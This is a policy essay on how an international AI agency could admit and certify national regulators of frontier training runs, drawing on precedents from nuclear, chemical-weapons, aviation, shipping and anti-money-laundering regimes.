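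GATT could work despite these exemptions because each founder still cut tariffs, which benefited the others. An AI agency would gain much less from exempt founders, since the most dangerous training runs take place on their territory. It would inspect regulators in countries with little frontier AI to regulate while the United States and China carried on as before. Exempting the leading developers would undermine the agency's purpose more than the nuclear exemption undermined the nuclear treaty's, because that treaty was mainly meant to stop weapons spreading to new states.

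The second course is to weaken the condition, which can happen without changing its text, as the euro shows. Countries adopting the currency were supposed to have public debt below 60 per cent of economic output, or falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. When governments chose the first members in 1998, Belgium and Italy each had debt of around 120 per cent. The others accepted that this debt was falling fast enough, partly because it was hard to imagine the project without the two countries. Once the founders had stretched the rule for countries they needed, it was harder to apply it strictly to the next applicant. Greece, which joined in 2001, later acknowledged that the deficit figures behind its entry had been wrong. An international AI agency could face both problems, with conditions stretched for the countries it needs and members admitted on inaccurate information.

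It is also unclear how far the agency would have to weaken the condition. If it dropped the requirement to oversee training and asked only for binding rules before public release and a legal power to withdraw a model, the EU would probably pass, and China might. The United States would fail at the federal level, because its review is voluntary and its only proven power comes from export law. Britain would fail outright. A condition that all four could meet today would require little more than a public body that tests models when companies agree, and dozens of countries could meet it without controlling anything.

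Waiting keeps the standard intact but may mean that the agency never starts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory commission has nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agency that had not yet started could likewise write its audit questions, train examiners and carry out trial audits, so that states knew exactly what they would have to change.

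Delay is more harmful in AI, however. The EU took more than three years to turn the proposal for the AI Act into law, and the FRONTIER Act, which would not create a licence, has not yet passed. Several generations of models could appear before two leading states had working authorities.

On this evidence, a modified version of the first course seems best to me, but "exemption" has to mean a delay with a fixed end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention let states join with their stockpiles and gave them ten years, extendable to 15, to destroy them under inspection. Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline of 2012, finishing in 2017 and 2023. But inspectors were present from the start, everyone could see how much was left, and the declared stockpiles were eventually destroyed.

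For AI, founders could take their seats at once and accept an audit in the first year, with the results made public. They would then have perhaps three years to pass. The treaty should make the penalty for missing that deadline automatic, since the other founders would be reluctant to vote for a penalty. For example, a founder without a certificate could lose its vote on standards and on other states' applications.

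The entry condition works better if states must meet it to be certified rather than to become members, as in the plan by Trager and colleagues. The founders could then run the agency without claiming to meet its standard, and no state would have to pretend that a voluntary review was a licence. But the reward for a certificate is trade with other certified states, so the first state to qualify would pay for a regulator without gaining any trade.

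The restrictions should therefore start only when several large markets have qualified. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could reach the emissions threshold only with Russia, which ratified in late 2004 after the EU had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. A threshold set too high would give the last large state the same power to demand concessions.

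An AI treaty could set the figure low enough for the EU and a few others to reach it without the United States or China. The EU could meet the condition by adding a waiting period to the AI Act, and Britain could do so by passing one statute. American and Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to want certification at home. They would also have a reason to lobby Washington and Beijing to break the scheme, and Trump's reaction to the Google fine suggests that the EU would face such opposition first.

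## Admitting states with little regulatory capacity

The leading AI states could at least afford the regulator that the entry condition requires. Most other governments would have to build one for an industry they do not have, and recruit specialists whom any AI company could hire away. The agency would exclude most of the world if it held these governments to the same standard as the United States, but if it exempted them, a developer could avoid oversight by moving its next training run to one of their countries.

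### Which states could host a large training run

The best recent count of countries with AI chips in the public cloud comes from Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bóxī Wú, who surveyed nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. They recorded which AI chips each company offered in each "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, across 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips, and South Africa the only one in Africa. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gives a total of 32 countries and says that more than 150 have no such chips.

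The figure of 24 is a poor guide to where a frontier training run could take place. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that this method shows which types of chip a location offers but not how many. A newer version, described in OECD's *AI compute*, puts a location in the top tier if it offers even one type of chip suited to training, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. A cloud region with 1,000 A100s would qualify, but running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would need about 25 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The count also excludes clusters that companies and governments keep for their own use, including many of the largest.

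AI computing is far more concentrated when measured by capacity. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, China 15 per cent, and all other countries 10 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel cited in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. These shares are rough because nobody has a full list of clusters. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its own database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and warns that national shares may change dramatically.

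In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States, and project that ten countries will have 93 per cent by 2030. The poorest countries hardly appear in any of these counts, and the World Bank puts low-income countries' share of rented data-centre capacity at less than 0.1 per cent.

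How many states have something to license also depends on the threshold. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens, using between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for 73 days, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from an American think tank. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives

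6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That run would need a licence if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, the example Trager and colleagues give, but not if it were 10²⁵. At the lower threshold, quite a few middle-sized countries would have a developer to supervise, while at 10²⁶ most national authorities would have nothing to do.

### Five months from nothing to a frontier model

An authority with nothing to license this year may have a great deal to license next year. Merrin, a second imaginary state, has cheap hydropower, no AI developer and a telecoms regulator with a dozen engineers. A foreign company builds a data centre there with 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy. In one day they perform

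10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days. Construction need not take long either. Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) notes that xAI and Nvidia built the Colossus supercomputer in the United States in 122 days. At that pace Merrin would go from an empty field to a finished frontier model in 151 days, which is less time than most parliaments need for a licensing act.

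The site would draw very roughly 150 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of the capacity that Xie and colleagues identified in 2024. Merrin's share of the world's computing power could therefore look negligible and still be enough. Even if the countries outside the top ten together had only 7 per cent of the 2024 total, they could power six such sites.

There would be some warning, because somebody has to sell Merrin's investor 100,000 chips, the exporting government may have to approve the sale, and the grid operator has to connect the site. But Merrin's own officials would be in a weak position once the site was running. The Tony Blair Institute gives a price of $10 billion for 462,000 of Nvidia's chips, or nearly $22,000 each. At that price, the chips in Merrin would cost more than $2 billion, which is more than some governments spend in a year.

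The investor would probably be foreign. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the ITU. Governments are trying to change this, and CNAS counted more new state-backed AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But more than 60 per cent of the projects in its index have a declared foreign partner, usually American.

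Foreign ownership gives a second government some control over the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and argues that Washington could regulate computing power already installed abroad through the companies that operate it. This would be a useful addition to export controls, which mostly work before delivery. But it doesn't help Merrin meet the entry condition while neither Washington nor Beijing requires a licence for training. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) starts from the opposite idea, that a state can impose rules on the computing power it hosts. Merrin would have that legal right from the first day but would lack the engineers to tell whether the company was telling the truth.

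### Borrowing the agency's inspectors

Trager and colleagues would let a state like Merrin ask their proposed IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf. The agency's engineers would examine the developer and the data centre, check the declared training run against the machines' records, and report to Merrin's government. Merrin would keep its legal powers, so only its officials could fine the company or close the site. At a state's request, the agency would also lend experts and help the state build a permanent regulator.

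Trager and colleagues expect this to save a state the cost of setting up a technical agency, retraining its staff whenever the standards change, and defending its files against hackers. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a minimal national authority needs 30 specialists at $200,000 each, or $6 million a year. Fifty states would need 1,500 specialists and $300 million a year. If only five of the fifty have a large site at any one time, the international agency could cover those five with 150 specialists for $30 million, or $600,000 for each of the fifty states. The saving in people may matter more than the money, since there probably aren't 1,500 qualified people willing to work for these governments.

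Outside inspectors may also be more believable than a state's own. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues think some states might also choose the service to enter the international market sooner, especially if they could not quickly build their own regulator.

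The arrangement fails if nobody acts on the inspectors' report. Suppose the inspectors find that the company in Merrin has started an unlicensed run. The responsible minister knows that the site pays a tenth of the country's taxes and asks for a second opinion, which arrives after the run is over. Trager and colleagues accept that a state would fully comply only if the monitoring were credibly linked to enforcement, but they do not specify how. Merrin's law could require a named official to issue a stop order within hours of the agency's report, and any dispute could be settled afterwards. It could also require the operator to pay a large deposit before switching the site on, so that Merrin would not have to collect a fine from a company richer than itself.

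Agency monitoring also removes the barrier that keeps foreign officials from seeing a developer's secrets. The developer's home government might forbid its companies to train in any country where IAIO staff could enter their facilities. For Merrin, the risk may be smaller than it seems, since Trager and colleagues point out that some states' own networks are too insecure to hold such data. A developer that wants neither the agency nor Merrin's regulator to see its methods can train in its home country.

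The agency would also be judging its own work. It would certify Merrin largely because its own inspectors did the monitoring, and a finding that they had missed something would embarrass the agency as much as Merrin. Trager and colleagues separate certification from firm monitoring within the organisation. An outside team should probably audit the monitoring branch too, using the same drills and trial applications that a national authority would face.

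### Sharing a regulator with the neighbours

Small states could instead set up a joint authority. In aviation, ICAO calls such bodies regional safety oversight organisations, and distinguishes those that only advise their members, those that inspect airlines for them, and those that issue certificates in their place. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, in Vanuatu, lends inspectors to island governments, which then make the decisions. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority acts as the regulator for six independent states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, none of which has enough aircraft to justify a full staff of its own.

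Each state's cost falls roughly in proportion to the number of members. If Merrin and five neighbours shared the 30 specialists in the earlier example, each would pay $1 million a year. But the regional team would have no work until one of the six acquired a large data centre, whereas the agency's inspectors move to wherever they are needed. Regional aviation inspectors have steady work because planes fly every day.

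Legal responsibility is another difficulty. Under the Chicago Convention, each state remains responsible for its own airlines, whoever inspects them, so a regional body needs matching laws in every member. An AI authority would need the power to stop a run in any of the six states without first asking the host government. Merrin might agree to this while it has no data centre and regret it when an investor arrives. The neighbours' interests would also differ. Merrin would get the jobs and taxes if it hosted the data centre, while all six would share the blame. If all six were instead competing for the same investor, each would want the regulator to be lenient with its own bid.

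A shared regulator's failure also affects every member state at once. In May 2020 the FAA moved the Eastern Caribbean states to Category 2 as a group because they shared one aviation authority. An AI agency could certify each state separately on the functions that remain national, such as prosecution, but if the shared inspectors were incompetent, it would have to withdraw all six certificates.

The EU's AI Office is the strongest example of a regional authority, with wealthy members and courts that can enforce its decisions. Six poor countries could pool their budgets but would have no expertise to share. A regional authority would therefore make most sense where at least one member, such as Brazil or South Africa, already had some engineers and computing facilities.

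### Relying on a stronger regulator's decision

Few countries can test every new medicine themselves, so many regulators start from another authority's work. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this reliance if the regulator gives the foreign assessment significant weight but makes its own decision and answers for it, and recognition if the regulator accepts the foreign decision.

It is difficult to know which regulators to trust. WHO assesses national medicines regulators against more than 250 indicators and rates them on a scale from 1 to 4. Level 3 means that the system is stable and works well, and level 4 means that it also keeps improving. WHO has said that around 70 per cent of countries fall short of level 3. It also keeps a separate list of authorities whose decisions others can rely on. Under one of WHO's procedures, the manufacturer agrees to let a national regulator read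 the full assessment of its product in confidence, and the regulator aims to decide within 90 days.

Merrin could handle AI licences in the same way. If the developer's home authority had approved a training run, Merrin would ask for the assessment, confirm that the run planned for its territory was the one approved, and check only local matters, such as whether the new building was secure. A handful of lawyers and engineers could do this. The home authority would already have done most of the difficult work in the procedure that *Certified Safe* describes, such as judging the forecast of a model's capabilities.

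However, no suitable authority exists yet. None of the four leading systems licenses training runs, so no home authority produces the assessment that Merrin would need. Britain's AI Security Institute might supply test results, but only for models that already exist. Reliance could become the cheapest route once two or three strong authorities are working, but it would help the first applicants little.

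Relying on another country's regulator also spreads that regulator's mistakes. Regulators around the world accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. Countries that had kept enough expertise to disagree were able to act first. Merrin should therefore have the legal power to refuse or stop a run that the home authority has approved, even if it seldom uses that power.

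It is harder to check that an AI model is the same one approved elsewhere than it is to check a pill. A pharmacist can compare the tablet on sale with the one in the file. A developer could win approval at home for one set of data and training methods and then change both in Merrin, where nobody would recognise the difference. Merrin can rely on a foreign regulator's expert judgement about an application, but someone still has to monitor the machines.

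### A lighter duty until something is built

The remaining option is to ask very little of a state while it has nothing to regulate. The IAEA has done this with nuclear safeguards since the early 1970s. A state without nuclear weapons must normally report all its nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. The IAEA offered states with very little nuclear material a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of these procedures as long as the state stayed below certain limits (for example, one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium) and had none of the material in a reactor or similar facility. Around 100 states have had such a protocol.

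The IAEA took three decades to fix a flaw in the original protocol. A state with a protocol did not have to submit an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA had no ordinary right to inspect the state. The agency therefore could not check whether the state met the protocol's conditions, and it might not learn of a new reactor until six months before fuel was loaded. By 2005 the IAEA had discovered secret nuclear work in several countries, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that the protocol was a weakness in the system. Saudi Arabia's application for a protocol that summer made the matter more urgent. The board changed the standard text in September.

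| | Original protocol | After 2005 | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States with little material and none in a facility | The same, but not a state that has decided to build a facility | States with no site above 1,000 chips and none planned |
| Initial report | Suspended | Required | List of data centres, their chips and their owners |
| Inspection | Suspended | The IAEA may visit | The agency may visit any site at short notice |
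| Notice of a new facility | Six months before material arrives | When the state decides to build | Before the state approves construction or a grid connection |

The limit of 1,000 chips, taken from Trager and colleagues, leaves a comfortable margin, because that many chips would need almost eight years at the usual rate to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The old six-month rule would not work for AI if the six months began at the start of training, because the company in Merrin could finish building and training in five months.

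Under the lighter duty, Merrin would need only a short statute that bans large training runs without permission, an office to receive notices, and consent to inspections. The difficulty comes when that duty ends, because Merrin would have about four months between the first notice and the first possible run, too little time to create a regulator from nothing. The statute should therefore provide that the agency's inspectors take over monitoring when a large site is approved, and that the site may not start until they arrive. A state could then join on the lighter terms at once without a later gap in supervision.

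A new standard text binds a state that accepted the old one only if that state agrees to the change. Some states with protocols had still not agreed to the 2005 changes nearly 20 years later. Saudi Arabia, which got its protocol approved just before the change, kept the old terms until the end of 2024, years after it began building a research reactor. An AI treaty should give the lighter terms an expiry date, so that a state has to accept the current version to renew them.

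### How states have carried out similar duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states join before they have passed laws to implement it. Since 1997 it has required each party to name or create a national authority and to make the treaty's prohibitions crimes under its own law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, supplies model laws and sends experts to help with drafting.

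In 2003 only about a third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had laws covering everything the OPCW considers essential. The members adopted an action plan to fix this by November 2005. In the OPCW's counts from the early 2020s, almost all of the 193 parties had a national authority, but only around three in five had complete laws, and the rest had partial laws or none. A government can name an authority by letter, but passing a law takes parliamentary time that is also needed for issues better known to voters.

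If the Chemical Weapons Convention had required states to pass complete implementing laws before joining, around 75 of today's parties would be outside it. Excluding them would have been a mistake, because OPCW inspectors can visit chemical plants only in states that have joined. However, the convention's best incentive, its restrictions on trade in certain chemicals with states outside the treaty, gave states a reason to join but not to pass a law afterward. An AI agency could give states a seat when they ratify, and access to advanced chips only once their statute is in force.

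Most of the states with missing laws have little chemical industry, and their governments may reasonably have had more urgent things to do. Patience is harder to justify with AI, because a chemical industry takes years to grow, while Merrin's data centre would take four months to build.

ICAO's help to Kyrgyzstan is a more encouraging precedent. ICAO audited the country in 2016 and declared a Significant Safety Concern, its most serious finding. Its staff then worked with technical experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, who trained Kyrgyz officials on site, while France, Britain and Singapore donated places on courses. Trager and colleagues note that the effort resolved the concern. Kyrgyzstan did not have to find or pay for all this expertise alone.

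The EU nevertheless kept Kyrgyz airlines out of its airspace until June 2026, ten years after the audit. Outside help evidently fixed the most dangerous fault long before foreign governments trusted the regulator as a whole. An AI agency that offered similar help should expect a state to need some supervision for years after the training courses end.

The agency would also have trouble finding experts to help these states. Few governments employ anyone who has supervised a frontier training run, and those that do may not want their staff working beside a rival's. Aviation is easier because dozens of countries have experienced inspectors, and sending them abroad raises little concern about stolen designs. The agency could start by lending its own staff, and should help applicants as well as members, because a state that has failed the entry condition needs help most.

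### Is the condition unfair?

Companies in two countries develop nearly all the leading models, but their products and accidents affect people everywhere. A hospital in Merrin can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack even if no Merrin company has ever trained a model. Under a strict entry condition, Merrin would have to pay for a regulator for an industry it doesn't have before it could vote on rules for the foreign companies whose models endanger it. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems. The condition would therefore exclude states for a widely known weakness that is hardly their fault.

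Britain and the United States test frontier models by agreement with the developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, asks why the other 191 states should go without the assurance these two receive. He cites the IAEA, whose inspections reassure countries that could never have built an inspection system themselves.

The usual reply is that pooled monitoring would let these states join, and it does address the objection about cost. Under this lighter requirement, Merrin could qualify with one statute and a small office, and developers' fees could pay for the agency's inspectors if a data centre were ever built there. A government that could not manage even this, perhaps because of a civil war, would still be excluded, but developers would be unlikely to put $2 billion of chips in its territory.

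The reply does much less to address the danger itself. Monitoring Merrin's territory protects other countries from models trained there, but Merrin's own risk comes from models trained in California or Hangzhou, and inspecting its empty data centres won't reduce that risk. To benefit from passing its statute, Merrin would need the results of tests on foreign models, prompt warnings about incidents, and help after a successful attack. If the treaty gave such states only a duty and a certificate, those least responsible for the danger would be doing the others a favour.

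It is also uncertain how much influence membership would give. More than 150 countries have no AI computing power, and with one vote each they could outvote all the others on where to set a compute threshold. The leading states would probably not accept that. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves ten seats on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI that would still include states without frontier developers. Merrin could then take part in decisions but would rarely determine the outcome. That seems defensible for technical standards, as long as its vote counts equally on matters such as who receives incident reports.

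A state that depended on the agency's inspectors might also hesitate to oppose the countries that pay for them. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the UN's wider plans, arguing that building AI capacity in poorer countries with private investment risks deepening their reliance on the companies that already dominate. If Merrin's regulator was trained by Microsoft engineers, used American cloud services and supervised an American data centre, it would be hard to believe that it was independent. Regular contributions from all members, rather than gifts from a few, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

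The entry condition would be much less unfair if Merrin, like the founders, could take its seat immediately and meet the condition only when it wanted a large data centre certified. Until then, the export rules would block large shipments of advanced chips to Merrin, but this would matter little to a country that was not going to buy them.

### Testing in common

Some people want middle powers to build their own capacity without waiting for an agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to pool their safety institutes' resources and share testing facilities and incident reports. They would make access to the countries' combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. Accascina proposes a small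 evaluation unit inside the UN, assembled from existing UN bodies such as its computing centre. AI companies would extend to this unit the voluntary agreements they have with the British and American governments.

Computing power should not be the main obstacle. Testing a model means running it, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. If a thorough evaluation needed 10 billion tokens from a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, it would take

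2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about 116 days' work for one chip at the usual rate. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true figure might be ten times higher, but 40 chips could still finish in a month. The University of Cape Town is building a shared AI facility for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, according to CNAS. At the price Microsoft paid, that sum would buy fewer than 200 chips, and a facility of that size could run serious tests.

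The testers would still need access to the model. They can download a model whose weights are public, but for any other they depend on the developer and, since the June directive against Anthropic, on the US government too. This is why LaForge and Orr's market condition is stronger than Accascina's voluntary agreements. A company might ignore Brazil's request to examine a model, but it would be more reluctant to lose customers in Brazil, India, Japan and the EU together.

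*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that the group should also jointly own enough computing power to fall back on. Otherwise, whoever controls the chips and models can disregard other countries' rules when they matter most. A shared reserve would make Merrin's threat to ban an unsafe foreign model more believable, because Merrin could keep its hospitals' AI services running after the ban. The reserve would cost far more than a testing laboratory, and the members would have to decide who could use it in an emergency.

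None of these plans requires participating states to license training runs, so joining a testing pool would not satisfy the entry condition. But it would give small states people able to question a developer's claims, which is the part they find hardest. If the pool's members also passed the short statute, the agency could accept the pool as their common technical adviser and leave each government to issue its own stop orders.

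## Detecting permissive regulators and withdrawing approval

Suppose Varland has passed its licensing act, staffed its authority and received its certificate. A new government then decides it wants more data centres. It leaves the act unchanged but promises developers a decision within ten days and lets them choose and pay the experts who assess their models. Foreign developers start moving their training runs to Varland.

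Unlike Merrin, which was willing to regulate but had no engineers, Varland has engineers and expects them to approve what they review, so training courses and borrowed inspectors would not help. The agency has to notice that Varland's regulator has become permissive, prove it, and withdraw the certificate over the government's resistance.

### Ships that choose their regulator

Shipping has had this problem for decades, because owners can choose a ship's regulator by choosing where to register it. The state of registration, called the flag state, is responsible for safety on board. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. *Maritime and other transport*, published by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists Greece, China and Japan as the largest owners at the start of 2026, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as the largest registers. A year earlier, those three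 registers held 46.5 per cent of the world fleet's capacity, according to UNCTAD.

A ship register that earns money from each ship has a reason to be lenient, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, argues that the worry about open registries has largely subsided. Liberia and the Marshall Islands control their fleets well enough with a few offices in the right ports, private inspection companies, and the power to strike a bad ship off the register. He is more concerned about states that could control their ships and choose not to. "Flags of deceit", a term from the shipping journal Lloyd's List, are states that knowingly register tankers carrying sanctioned oil. Gabon let a company from the United Arab Emirates run its register in 2018, and by 2024 these tankers had made it the fastest-growing register in the world.

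The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits flag states much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. IMO (2026) reports that it has audited 168 states, or 94 per cent of its members, since the audits became compulsory in 2016. The first cycle took ten years. A second begins in July 2027 and will add continuous monitoring, with more attention to higher-risk states.

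The IMO cannot itself punish a flag state, but ports can, because their inspectors may board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner repairs serious faults. Most European coastal states and Canada coordinate this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). They publish the results by flag, on a white list for good performers, a grey list and a black list. The totals below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the rates are calculated from them.

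| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 139 | 1 | 0.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

South Korea has a lower rate than Panama but a worse listing, because the method allows for luck. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets the acceptable detention rate at 7 per cent. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if it has more detentions than

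0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*).

The formula gives 25 for Comoros, and inspectors detained 59 of its ships. To reach the white list, a flag needs fewer detentions than the formula gives when its plus signs are changed to minus signs. South Korea just missed that limit. Panama's detention rate is well above the average for all flags, but it has so many inspections that chance could hardly explain a rate below 7 per cent.

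The IMO's audits play only a small part in this system. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. The flag doesn't have to do well in the audit, and all 40 white-listed flags met the requirement, so only detention records separated the flags that qualified from those that didn't. An AI agency would learn just as little about a national regulator's quality from the mere fact that it had been audited.

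### Whether port inspections raised standards

The Paris MoU began choosing ships to inspect by risk in 2011. According to SWZ Maritime, annual inspections fell from roughly 24,000 to 18,000 between 2008 and 2017, while detentions fell from about 1,200 to 700. The detention rate dropped from 5 per cent to about 4. Inspectors were concentrating on riskier ships by the end of that period, so the rate should have risen if nothing had improved.

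More direct evidence comes from following the same ships. *On ship Detentions* (2023) cites a 2008 study by Pierre Cariou and colleagues, who found that inspections significantly reduced the number of faults on a ship. Research on 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents also found a measurable effect on very serious accidents, but not on lesser ones. So inspections probably make ships safer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Detentions also depend on the inspectors, since European countries differ significantly in how often they find faults.

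Some owners respond by changing flags instead of repairing their ships. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change their flag or the private company that certifies them. Closing one lax register may just move its ships to another. The registers of Gabon and Comoros shrank in 2025 after Western sanctions on the company that had run them, while Benin's grew about 500-fold in a year.

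The recent figures are less encouraging. The detention rate rose from 4.03 per cent in 2024 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no single cause. *On ship Detentions* finds that detentions rise when shipping is booming, perhaps because owners then take more risks to keep their ships earning. The Paris MoU also warns of substandard ships that pass its members' coasts without calling at a port. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate of about 600 tankers in this shadow fleet, or 17 per cent of the world's tankers.

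Certified states could inspect AI models in a similar way. Their testers would examine foreign models on sale in their markets and publish the failures, grouped by the state that licensed each model. If models licensed in Varland repeatedly lacked safeguards that their licences required, the agency would have independent evidence against Varland's authority. However, the testers would miss any model that a developer used only in its own laboratory. There may also be too few models to judge a state by. The Paris MoU does not list a flag that has had fewer than 30 inspections in three years, and few states will license 30 frontier models in that time.

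### What grey-listing does

FATF puts countries on its grey list when they have serious weaknesses in their money-laundering controls and have agreed to fix them by a deadline. Banks have to take a country's risk into account, and may find that a small customer there isn't worth the extra checks, even though FATF does not tell them to avoid grey-listed countries.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to select comparison variables for 89 developing and emerging economies. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country was gray-listed. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect on payments between banks. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the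 number they sent did not change. Other researchers have found no general effect on bank flows to offshore centres. Countries often get listed when they have other troubles that would also deter investors, so the larger estimate deserves some caution.

There is better evidence that listing changes laws than that it changes enforcement. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime to FATF's standard. That does not show that they then caught more people financing terrorism. FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list in 2015, put it back in 2018 and removed it again in 2022. Pakistan had probably not changed its practices much before the first removal, though FATF had also begun to pay more attention to results by the time it relisted the country.

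Undercover tests are good at exposing cosmetic compliance. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to hide their identity and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. International rules required the firms to ask for identification, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so an examiner who relied on reputation would have been wrong about which firms were more compliant.

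### The charge that listing is political

Critics say that FATF lists weak countries and spares powerful ones. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, but did not grey-list it. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. Pakistan's government said this proved that India was using FATF for political ends. According to press reports, Pakistan's friends China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed its 2018 listing, which went ahead after China and Saudi Arabia gave way.

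FATF replies that it is a technical body, applies the same published criteria to everyone and decides by consensus among its members, so no single country can put another on the list. The United States had good ratings for most outcomes in 2016 and did not meet the criteria for a listing. FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2024 it changed its rules to concentrate on its members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors. The poorest countries now normally face a listing review only if they pose a significant risk.

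This is a fairly good answer to the charge that FATF invents faults, since Pakistan did have serious ones. It is less convincing about how FATF chooses which countries to list. A consensus rule stops one hostile government from getting a rival listed, but it also lets a few friendly governments protect an ally. The criteria also depend on the number of bad ratings, so a very large financial centre with one severe weakness can stay off the list while a small country with many moderate weaknesses goes on it. An AI agency would have the same problem if it treated a lax regulator that oversees ten frontier developers the same as a lax regulator that oversees none. It should set stricter limits for states where a failure would do the most damage, even though those states will dislike this more than others.

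### How a trusted regulator failed

Varland changed its policy deliberately, but a regulator can also become permissive by gradually handing its work to the firm it oversees. The best-known case is the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA, which approved the aircraft in March 2017, had scored about 90 per cent in ICAO's audit and was the authority that other countries copied. Two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

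American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The company's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could never afford to hire them all. But these employees depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

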